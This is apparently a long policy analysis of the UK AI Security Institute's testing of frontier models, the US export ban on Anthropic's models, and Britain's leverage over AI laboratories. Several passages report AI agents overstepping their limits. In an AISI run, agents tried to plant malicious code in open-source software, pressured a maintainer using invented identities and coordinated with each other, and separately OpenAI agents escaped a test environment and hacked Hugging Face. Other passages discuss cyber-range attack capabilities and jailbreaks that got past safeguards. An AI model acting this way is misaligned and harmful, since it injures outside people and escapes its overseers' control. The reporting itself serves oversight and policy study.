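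A real attack on a company takes many such steps in sequence, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos never finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the office network.

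Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can carry out the attack, but the sample is too small to give a good estimate of how often it would work. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI also acknowledged that its test ranges are easier than many real targets, because they have no active defenders and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

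Part of this was out of date within weeks. In mid-May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. A developer can keep improving a model after AISI tests it, so a single test before launch may understate the capabilities of the version customers eventually use.

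Anthropic had already decided to limit Mythos to selected organisations when it announced the model. AISI's results gave British companies and regulators an independent reason to take the danger seriously. They also supported Anthropic's decision, but there is no sign that they caused it.

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in July in which AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one by running seven models on them, and the actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs. Staff had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35.

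In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into publicly used open-source software. It researched the project's maintainers and pressed one of them to approve the change, using several invented identities, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Because the runs affected one another, nine in 43 can't be taken as the rate at which Mythos 5 would misbehave elsewhere.

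AISI found no resulting harm. It attributed the behaviour partly to the difficulty of the task and to faulty instructions, which in some runs led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. The behaviour began on 25 July, and staff shut everything down within an hour of the first alert on 28 July. The alert came from general network security because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation as it ran. The institute admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

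An accident like this could reduce the trust on which AISI's access depends. AISI disclosed the incident within nine days, which probably helped, and it plans an independent review by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. The incident also gave Anthropic and OpenAI unusual evidence about how their models pursue a goal without the usual restraints. To act on it, the companies would probably have to change how they train models, and prompting that would be a deeper kind of influence than getting them to fix a filter. AISI is investigating with both companies, but so far it has announced changes only to its own practice: tighter network controls, live monitoring, and checks that a task can be solved in the intended way.

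The third notable piece of work was a four-page letter that AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister on 29 November, published the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. In the passages that Burnham read to MPs, which Byrne reproduces, the directors reported evidence that companies' use of AI to build new models was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. They also warned, with similar uncertainty, that capabilities could outrun human oversight. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports their judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more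 powerful systems.

Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda and had been talking to the companies himself, so the letter probably strengthened and sped up a change of position that was already under way. It contained no request to any particular developer, and a few days later there was no sign that any developer had changed its plans.

### What developers changed

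The government says that AISI's tests lead companies to change their models. In March 2026, in an answer recorded by Parallel Parliament, Narayan, the minister responsible for the institute, wrote that before releasing their models, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed a large number of vulnerabilities found by AISI. A month later he wrote of "tangible changes to AI models before deployment". He did not name a model or describe a change in either answer.

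Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* recounts that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in autumn 2025 on voluntary work with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic had let government testers attack early versions of the classifiers that protect its Claude models, and the testers found a general way past them. Anthropic says it then restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness, not just the method the testers had found.

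Anthropic's rebuilding of its safeguard system is about the best evidence there is that testing gives Britain a say. The company itself described the change and said who had prompted it, and the work took time that engineers could have spent on something else. But Anthropic had invited the attack to find weaknesses in its classifiers, and it was also paying private hackers to look for similar ones. Its account credits the British and American institutes together. Without AISI, the company might well have found the weakness anyway, though later and perhaps after criminals had.

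OpenAI's case is similar. AISI sent it more than a dozen reports on the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. OpenAI said that some of these reports led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in how it enforces its rules or trains its classifiers. But the British contribution may be replaceable. In the same account, OpenAI said that CAISI found a separate security flaw in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI repaired within one business day.

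Maynard's remark about an unverified "final configuration" of GPT-5.5 suggests that OpenAI changed the safeguards after AISI had tested an earlier version. If OpenAI did this because of AISI's findings, the testing influenced the product. However, AISI could not confirm that the new version was any better.

The launch of Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards, suggests that expertise alone is not enough to give Britain a say. On 16 June a peer told the House of Lords, in proceedings reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), that AISI had found ways round the safeguards before launch, including some that could yield instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister did not contest this. She replied that AISI had tested both models and that the government had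 worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise British companies and regulators. Anthropic may have closed some of the holes before launch, and no safeguard is perfect, so releasing a model with known weaknesses is not always reckless. But if the peer's account is right, a serious British finding did not stop the launch. Soon afterwards, the American government cut off foreign users' access to both models, including AISI's.

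In the cases companies have described, AISI's findings led them to change the classifiers, monitoring and account suspension rules around a model. These changes affect how a developer builds its product and make it harder for criminals to misuse, but the company wanted to make them once it knew of the problem. No developer has publicly described delaying a launch, or giving up a capability it wanted, because AISI asked it to.

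AISI's work does not give Britain much leverage either. Companies value the tests, partly because government staff can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and hostile states that private testers lack. But CAISI has similar advantages, and several private organisations also test models. Britain could not credibly threaten to stop testing, because refusing to examine the next Claude would cut the British government off from its early view of the risks, while Anthropic would lose some useful bug reports.

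The effect on the whole industry is harder to isolate. In December 2025 AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests, found that safeguards were improving but that those on every system tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. AISI's persistent attacks on the safeguards presumably contributed to the improvement, but so did the companies' fear of a scandal.

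British methods might have a larger effect if a more powerful government adopted them. The Star reported in May that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to AISI's approach. Such rules would bind developers in a way that British advice cannot. But the administration may not have taken the idea from Britain, since American officials have been testing models alongside AISI since 2024.

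### The case for legal powers

If companies already fix most of what AISI finds, a law would matter mainly when they would rather not. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in November that nothing guarantees action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's own. The peer who raised Fable 5 wanted AISI to have statutory power to delay or prevent a launch in Britain. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

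In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, then asked in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. A check before release would not have helped much, because the agents did the damage during the developer's own testing. AISI also concluded from its own incident that capable agents can do harm in a research setting before any customer has used them. A power that began only when a company was ready to sell a model would come too late to prevent such harm, which is presumably why the business committee's list of gaps includes controls on training and on companies' internal use of models.

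Drafting such a power would be difficult. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that a law would have to specify whether the test covers only the underlying model or also the agent built on it, including its tools, passwords and network access. A model that is fairly harmless in a chat window can be dangerous when it has an internet connection and someone's login details.

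Ministers have shifted on whether to make testing compulsory. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, promised AI legislation when asked whether the government would require testing before release. In October Baroness Lloyd was asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, and replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne in September 2026 that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

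Narayan set out the case for caution most fully at the July hearing. He argued that Britain had already gained, through skill, the access to models that a testing law would be meant to secure. None of the companies trains its models in Britain or is legally based there, he said, so they cooperate by choice. He called this access "very tenuous" and thought that anyone proposing to replace the arrangement had to show that Britain would keep its access, though he did not rule out a statute. He also doubted that stopping models was practicable when capable Chinese ones were spreading freely, and preferred to prepare the country to withstand them.

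The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* makes the related argument that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its position as a trusted and independent technical body. This argument has some merit, because a law can make a company give AISI access to a model much more easily than it can make the company's engineers helpful. The 2025 tests worked well because the companies volunteered unfinished safeguards and explained how the safeguards worked. A company that expected a fine or a ban might communicate through its lawyers, provide only what the law required, and wait until a week before launch to do so.

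Yet the companies would still have some reasons to cooperate. They would want to hear about dangerous faults before their customers did, and a government institute's approval would still be worth having. And if AISI can keep its access only as long as its findings have no unwelcome consequences, as the argument from trust implies, that access gives Britain knowledge of the models but very little say over them.

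Britain could reduce this difficulty by having one body test models and another enforce the rules. It does this in aviation, where one body investigates accidents and another regulates airlines, so that pilots and engineers can speak fairly freely to the investigators. The human rights committee's new body could hold the powers while AISI went on testing. This would help only up to a point, because developers would know that a really alarming result was bound to reach the regulator. Parliament could limit what AISI had to pass on, for example to faults that the company had refused to fix. That would give the company a reason to fix them and give AISI bargaining power it now lacks.

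A body with such powers would also need to answer to Parliament more readily than AISI has. Replying slowly to a committee is a minor failing in a research unit but would be more serious in an office that could keep a product off the market. In July the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI as part of its inquiry into AI and work. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and that AISI had then proposed a date in the recess, when members would be away. He wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". AISI gave evidence on 13 October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that OpenAI, Anthropic,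 Meta and Google DeepMind appeared at the same session and faced questions about how they work with the institute.

Burnham's proposals of 30 November leave the present arrangement in place, but his idea of putting independent experts inside the laboratories would extend it. The experts could watch a model during training and internal use, stages at which the July accidents showed that harm can occur. They would have months to raise a concern instead of a few days before launch. For now, the prime minister can only ask the companies to let them in.

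## How far does American control of the developers limit Britain?

AISI can test an American model only if the developer offers it and the American government allows the developer to do so. Nobody paid much attention to the second condition until June 2026, because the government had never used export law to stop a company from sharing a finished model with foreigners. It then did so with a single letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented.

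### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to approved organisations. American oversight of such releases was then supposed to be voluntary. A week earlier President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to submit new models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), lobbyists had reportedly got the period cut from 90 days.

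The directive reached Anthropic at 5.21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, late evening in Britain. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

The Commerce Department had sent an "is-informed" letter, signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Most export controls are published rules that list goods and destinations, but an is-informed letter tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular product. The department can send one without consulting anybody, and had used such letters in 2022 to stop Nvidia selling its best AI chips to China. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country,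 so the order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

The ban's legal basis was open to challenge. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* recounts that export specialists told Reuters that customers use these models remotely and nothing physically leaves the country. Anthropic complied anyway. It could not quickly sort customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

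The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak of Fable 5, and The Next Web names Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, as the person who reportedly raised it. The method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws it found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that AISI, the American government and private testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI therefore had evidence directly relevant to the decision, but there is no sign that the Commerce Department asked for it.

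### Britain asks for an exemption

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access. The Next Web reported that an anonymous source close to Trump had told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. Starmer was due to see Trump at the G7 summit in Évian. Insiders expected the president to eventually lift the controls for everyone rather than exempt one ally. Britain got no exemption before the controls ended, though the source's remark was not a formal refusal.

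Ministers said little in public. On 16 June a minister told the Lords that the British government was in touch with the US government and watching closely, according to proceedings reproduced by Westminster Brief. Asked whether the Americans had promised to lift the controls if Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak, she said it was not for her to discuss US export decisions.

She stressed that AISI had tested both models before their release, but did not say that it could still use them. The order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for allied governments, and Anthropic had in any case turned the models off. Chatham House said foreign safety institutes were among those shut out. AISI kept the results of its earlier tests, but it presumably could not check any changes Anthropic was making to satisfy the Commerce Department.

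The immediate damage in Britain was probably small. The Next Web describes hospitals, financial firms and government researchers whose tools stopped working without warning. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and most could go back to an older model. The same order would do far more harm to a hospital that had relied on a model for two years. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was more worried about defence, since armed forces now use the most capable models in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity.

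### How access came back

Anthropic's staff met Commerce Department officials and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in Washington on Monday 15 June. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, from companies including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the US government to drop the controls because they were stopping defenders from finding and fixing flaws.

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreigners because Anthropic and the government were still deciding which international partners could have it.

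Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the American government more early access to its models to get the controls lifted, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This is influence in the strict sense, because a state made a developer withdraw a product it wanted to sell, and the developer changed the product to get it back on the market. According to one peer, AISI had also found ways round Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The American evidence seems to have been no stronger than the British, but the Commerce Department got a different result because it could take the model off the market.

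OpenAI came under similar pressure over its next models. In late June the company released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna only to "a small group of trusted partners", reportedly at the American government's request. The restriction ended after twelve days, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026).

These weeks produced an informal system of consent. No American statute requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model, and the 30-day testing period is voluntary. But every developer now knows that the Commerce Department can intervene by letter at short notice, so it has a strong reason to get officials' agreement first. The administration has also drawn up an AI security framework but declined to make it public. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that organisations on the left and the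 right have asked for its release. British officials negotiating over access may therefore be dealing with rules they have not seen. At the G7, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced capabilities, which would at least let a country know whether it had access.

### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain already had an agreement with the United States on AI, the Tech Prosperity Deal, which Starmer and Trump signed on 18 September 2025 during Trump's state visit. It is a non-binding memorandum covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. On AI, the two governments promised joint research and a closer partnership between AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, including staff exchanges and shared work on measuring what models can do. American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time.

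The memorandum would take effect only alongside substantive progress on a wider trade agreement that the two countries had outlined in May 2025. In December 2025 the Americans suspended work on the memorandum because they thought Britain was moving too slowly on trade. Their reported complaints included British food standards and the digital services tax, which falls mainly on large American technology companies. The condition gave Washington a way to use cooperation on AI to press for concessions on other matters.

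The deal would probably not have helped in June even if it had been working. It did not promise Britain access to any particular model, and a memorandum cannot override a licence requirement in American law. The same goes for Britain's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic may have intended to keep working with AISI, but from the evening of 12 June it would have needed a licence to do so.

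### "At the whim of its partners"

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the problem within a week of the controls ending, in *Science diplomacy* (2026), published on 7 July. The report is mostly about how Britain uses its scientific strength abroad, but it also warns that foreign powers could cut British researchers off from key technologies in AI, space and quantum computing, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) quotes the committee's view that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies".

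The committee opened the inquiry in April 2025 and took health, quantum technology and space as its three case studies. It had not set out to study AI, and its conclusion about AI rests largely on the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which came when the work was nearly done. The restrictions are good evidence that a cut-off can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often to expect one or how long it might last.

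Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, told the Commons on 9 July that the ban on foreigners was a watershed that proved "there is actually a kill switch" (Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026)). The phrase fits models that run on the developer's own servers, as Anthropic's best ones do. The US government could not have switched off a Chinese model whose weights a British company had already downloaded, though relying on Chinese models has its own risks.

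The government sorts technologies by whether Britain should own them, develop them with partners or secure access to them. The committee found that the government applied this scheme too broadly to guide decisions. AI, for example, includes chips, data centres and models, and Britain might sensibly own one, develop another with partners and buy access to the third. MPs asked ministers to define technological sovereignty, identify the dependencies that matter most and use the answers to guide what the state buys and invests in.

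Ministers had so far refused to list the capabilities they want under British control, citing national security, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Onwurah questioned this argument, telling MPs that China and Russia probably knew Britain's weaknesses quite well, whereas British start-ups needed to know which technologies the government intended to support. She called for "a realistic plan", Computer Weekly reported.

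Narayan gave the government's view on 8 July, the day after the report came out, in evidence to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) inquiry. He said a country was sovereign if it could get the inputs it needed and shape the technology to fit its values, and that Britain did not have to make everything itself. He described a "ladder of strategic leverage": Britain would first secure enough foreign chips, then buy from several suppliers, and finally build its own products in a few fields. He expected this to give Britain much more leverage over the next five years than it had had in the previous 15 to 20.

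The ladder is a reasonable plan for chips, but in June Britain lost access to Fable 5, which a data centre with Nvidia chips cannot run unless Anthropic supplies the model. Buying from several developers would help if the American government restricted only one of them, but it had just restricted two within a month, and the strongest alternatives were Chinese. Only the ladder's final step, making something that the Americans need, might discourage them from cutting Britain off.

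Narayan also said that the government was not trying to spend "a huge amount of public money" on a frontier language model. According to Onwurah, the technology secretary told her committee on the same day that she wanted sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and computing capacity. The two statements are compatible if the technology secretary meant models for fields such as drug discovery, where Narayan thought Britain was strong, but the ambiguity helps explain why MPs were asking for a definition.

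Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, had told the Lords in June that the institute could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". A model that cheap could be a useful fallback for public services, but it would be far behind the models that the US government had restricted. The minister promised to look into the idea.

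### A hasty order or a settled policy?

AISI had tested the models and had good relations with Anthropic, and the prime minister asked for help personally or through his staff, but none of this visibly shortened the June ban. This could suggest that British expertise has no influence once Washington decides to act.

There is a good case against reading so much into the episode. The administration acted in a hurry, on evidence that Anthropic had received only verbally, and used the legal tool available. Export controls apply to foreigners by their nature. An official who wanted Fable 5 off the market, but had no statute for recalling a model, could bar foreigners and leave Anthropic to conclude that it had to shut everyone out. On this view, Britain was caught up in a dispute between the Trump administration and an American company. The two were already in court over the Pentagon's decision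 to label Anthropic a risk to its supply chain.

A more deliberate policy might well treat Britain better. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that largely exempted Britain and 17 other close allies from its limits on advanced chips and on the weights of the strongest models. The Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

However, the order of 12 June did not bar Americans. They lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from its other users. By 26 June, the US government had had two weeks to think and could choose who got Mythos 5. It chose only American organisations, so this more considered decision also excluded Britain.

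Britain fared worse on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, although comparable American organisations did get it, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was the first major model kept from the institute before launch. There was no public order this time, and Anthropic gave no explanation. British officials feared that American companies were falling into line with the administration. That same week, Anthropic gave the European Union's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5.

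Anthropic could have had its own reasons for refusing. After July's accident at AISI, which mostly involved Mythos 5, the company may have wanted better controls before handing over a stronger version. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before, which suggests that Washington had not imposed a general ban by then. But on 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test new models from either company, which was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The accident does not easily explain why both companies refused at the same time.

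The likelier explanation appeared in October, when Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported, citing The Telegraph, that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. If that is right, the administration had specifically decided to block Britain, outside any emergency and while American testers carried on. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, had already described AISI's access as a system of patronage that depended on the goodwill of the companies and, officials suspected, of the American government.

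The reversal is also evidence against the most pessimistic view of Britain's position. In June a source close to the president ruled out special treatment for Britain, but about four months later British testers apparently got their access back. Perhaps American officials wanted AISI's results again, or the companies wanted a second government's opinion of their models, or British ministers offered something in return. Nobody has published the reasons, so the reversal shows that the US government can change its position on Britain, but not that British expertise caused the change.

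Needing the White House's permission to keep testing models may also make Britain more cautious, because it has to consider how the White House will react to proposals for international regulation of AI. Butcher called the reversal a big win but expected a fight to follow, because the British government was preparing to call for such regulation. Burnham still put forward his proposals on 30 November, but he did not propose any law that would bind an American developer.

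*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), written after the reversal, still said that AISI's way of working had been under threat, and argued that the institute should prove its value beyond its relationships with the frontier developers. Some of its work does not depend on their cooperation. AISI can test any model on public sale in Britain, and other organisations already use the testing software it publishes. But by the time a model is on sale, its developer has already made the decisions that Britain hoped to influence.

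## Do researchers and laboratories in London give Britain a hold?

The order of 12 June stopped finished American models from reaching Britain, but some of the people who build Google's models work in London. Google DeepMind employs about 2,000 people in Britain, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*, and OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their London offices. If these companies could not do without their London staff, Britain might have a hold over them that did not depend on AISI's reputation.

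### An American laboratory with a London address

When Google bought DeepMind for about £400 million in 2014, British politicians took little notice. Davies records in *A Lost Decade?* that the government made no formal statement, and that the company's only mention in Parliament that year came in a Lords debate several months after the sale. DeepMind gave access to compute as one reason for selling. In 2018 Ian Hogarth, who later chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, asked whether the government should have blocked the deal and whether it could still buy the company back.

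DeepMind was a separate entity within Google until 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, builds Gemini, Google's family of frontier models. Demis Hassabis ran it until 5 August 2026, when he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) described the change as a move away from daily management towards long-term strategy and scientific uses of AI.

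Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's former chief technology officer, now runs it and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. According to 9to5Google (2026), he oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the teams behind the Gemini app. He used to work in London, but Reuters (2025) reported in June that he was moving to California. He and Pichai, both in California, presumably now decide whether to release a Gemini model and with what safeguards.

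London staff contribute research and engineering to Gemini, but according to Narayan, Google trains the models abroad. Whether Britain hosts a frontier developer therefore depends on whether the test is headquarters, which Schwab and colleagues use, or ownership. Headquarters are a fair guide to where many of the researchers live and whose employment law covers them, but ownership is a better guide to who can overrule them and so control what Google builds and releases. The London headquarters has mattered less since Hassabis gave up daily control.

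Britain's reputation for AI research depends heavily on DeepMind, whoever owns it. Davies cites 2023 figures that put Britain's share of citations among the 100 leading recent AI papers at 7.2 per cent with DeepMind and 1.9 per cent without it.

### Who works in London, and who is leaving DeepMind

OpenAI had only about 30 researchers in London early in 2026, when it announced that the city would become its largest research hub outside the United States. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told City AM that the London team had already worked on GPT-5.2 and on Codex, the company's coding agent, and would "own key components" of its frontier research. OpenAI would not say how many people it planned to hire or how much it would spend.

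Anthropic has taken London offices for 800 people, roughly four times its headcount there at the time, according to The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London*. AI companies leased 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together. But a lease shows only how much space a company expects to need, and many of the people who fill these offices will be selling AI to British businesses.

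The best recent data on researchers come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where skilled people work. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported Zeki's findings in August. Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies worldwide. It left out managers, interns, sales staff and anyone in a non-technical job. The true number is probably higher, because people who share little about their careers publicly are easy to miss.

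In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49 per cent of these companies' research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6 per cent, the steepest drop Zeki found for a major laboratory in any region. Worldwide, DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two by the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to one. Of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

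DeepMind is still growing, however. Its research and engineering staff has increased by about 27 per cent a year since 2022, compared with 97 per cent at OpenAI and 152 per cent at Anthropic, which both started much smaller. Much of the fall in DeepMind's share is therefore due to the growth of rivals that barely recruited in Europe four years ago.

DeepMind probably ended the past year with at least as many specialists in language and multimodal models as it had at the start, despite Zeki's finding that it is losing ground in language models. These specialists made up 19.2 per cent of the year's leavers and 15.6 per cent of the joiners. If about two people joined the laboratory for every one who left, about 31 specialists arrived for every 19 who left. The laboratory may still have lost its most experienced people in the field.

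The reasons staff gave Nolan for leaving included pay, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. Some had joined to do open-ended science but ended up improving a Google product. In 2025 DeepMind also introduced a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, the protein-structure system for which Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize, have left.

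This doesn't necessarily mean that Britain is losing researchers. Zeki's region runs from Ireland to South Africa, and someone who leaves DeepMind for Anthropic may only be changing offices within the same London district. Competition could even help Britain a little by making its research base less dependent on Google, though most of the new employers are American too.

### Staff who press their employer

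Google's employees have changed the company's plans before. In 2018 thousands of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI in drone operations, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract and published a commitment not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. The commitment constrained what the company would build, but Google removed it from its website in February 2025.

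Employees have had less success since. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal, but Google went ahead. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees resigned publicly over it. Current and former staff had already told Fortune that lay-offs across the industry and the cost of AI had weakened their bargaining position. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes how DeepMind's British staff set out to regain that position by forming a union.

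The staff want Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli armed forces, restore the 2018 commitment, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) said that 98 per cent of its members at DeepMind backed the bid to unionise, though other employees had no vote. On 20 May, Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google had declined to recognise the CWU and its partner, Unite, but would meet them through Acas, the public body that mediates employment disputes.

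Those meetings did not settle the matter, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot if enough staff support recognition. Google would have to respect the result. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which draws on a report in WIRED, put the number of staff covered at about 1,000, all in product-focused roles. Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

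British law helps the unions in other ways. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that a new right for unions to enter workplaces had led Google to admit Prospect, another union, to its British offices.

Winning the ballot might bring the staff less than they hope. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the unions, reported on 1 December that a vote was near. Google argues that a win would let the staff bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts it accepts. The law largely supports this, because compulsory recognition in Britain covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to discuss more. The staff could still strike over those terms, and a strike by people who maintain Gemini would be expensive. But even a right to refuse military work would not stop Google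 from giving that work to a team in California.

The staff's clearest gain so far in 2026 concerns their freedom to criticise the company. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over DeepMind's military contracts, published an employment agreement that barred staff from criticising the company for life. Colleagues objected that the clause might silence warnings about dangerous AI. In November, International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that Google would ease the terms for new recruits, and Steinhorn writes that Google is also looking at existing contracts.

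British law already overrides such a clause when a worker makes a protected disclosure, for example about a crime or a danger to health and safety. Researchers are often the first to know when something goes wrong with a model, so their freedom to speak could matter a good deal to a government with no power to inspect the laboratory.

But pressure from London staff is not the same as British influence, because the employees are pursuing their own aims, which ministers may not share. Narayan worried in July about British forces losing access to frontier models, whereas the union wants to restrict military use of the models. Parliament's employment laws make Google listen to its staff, but Parliament has no say in what they ask for.

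### What it would cost a laboratory to leave

A British government might instead rely on the companies' reluctance to leave London. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's managers worry so much about losing experienced researchers that the laboratory has made no lay-offs in years. If Google ordered its London researchers to move to California, many would refuse, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta could hire them in London. This would delay Google's work on Gemini and give its rivals some of its best staff.

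The cost of leaving protects London against a sudden closure, but much less against a gradual move of work elsewhere. A company can put its new teams in other places, let people transfer when they like and allow the London office to shrink. When Kavukcuoglu moved to California, the management of Gemini moved with him, though no London office closed. DeepMind also opened a research laboratory in Singapore in November 2025.

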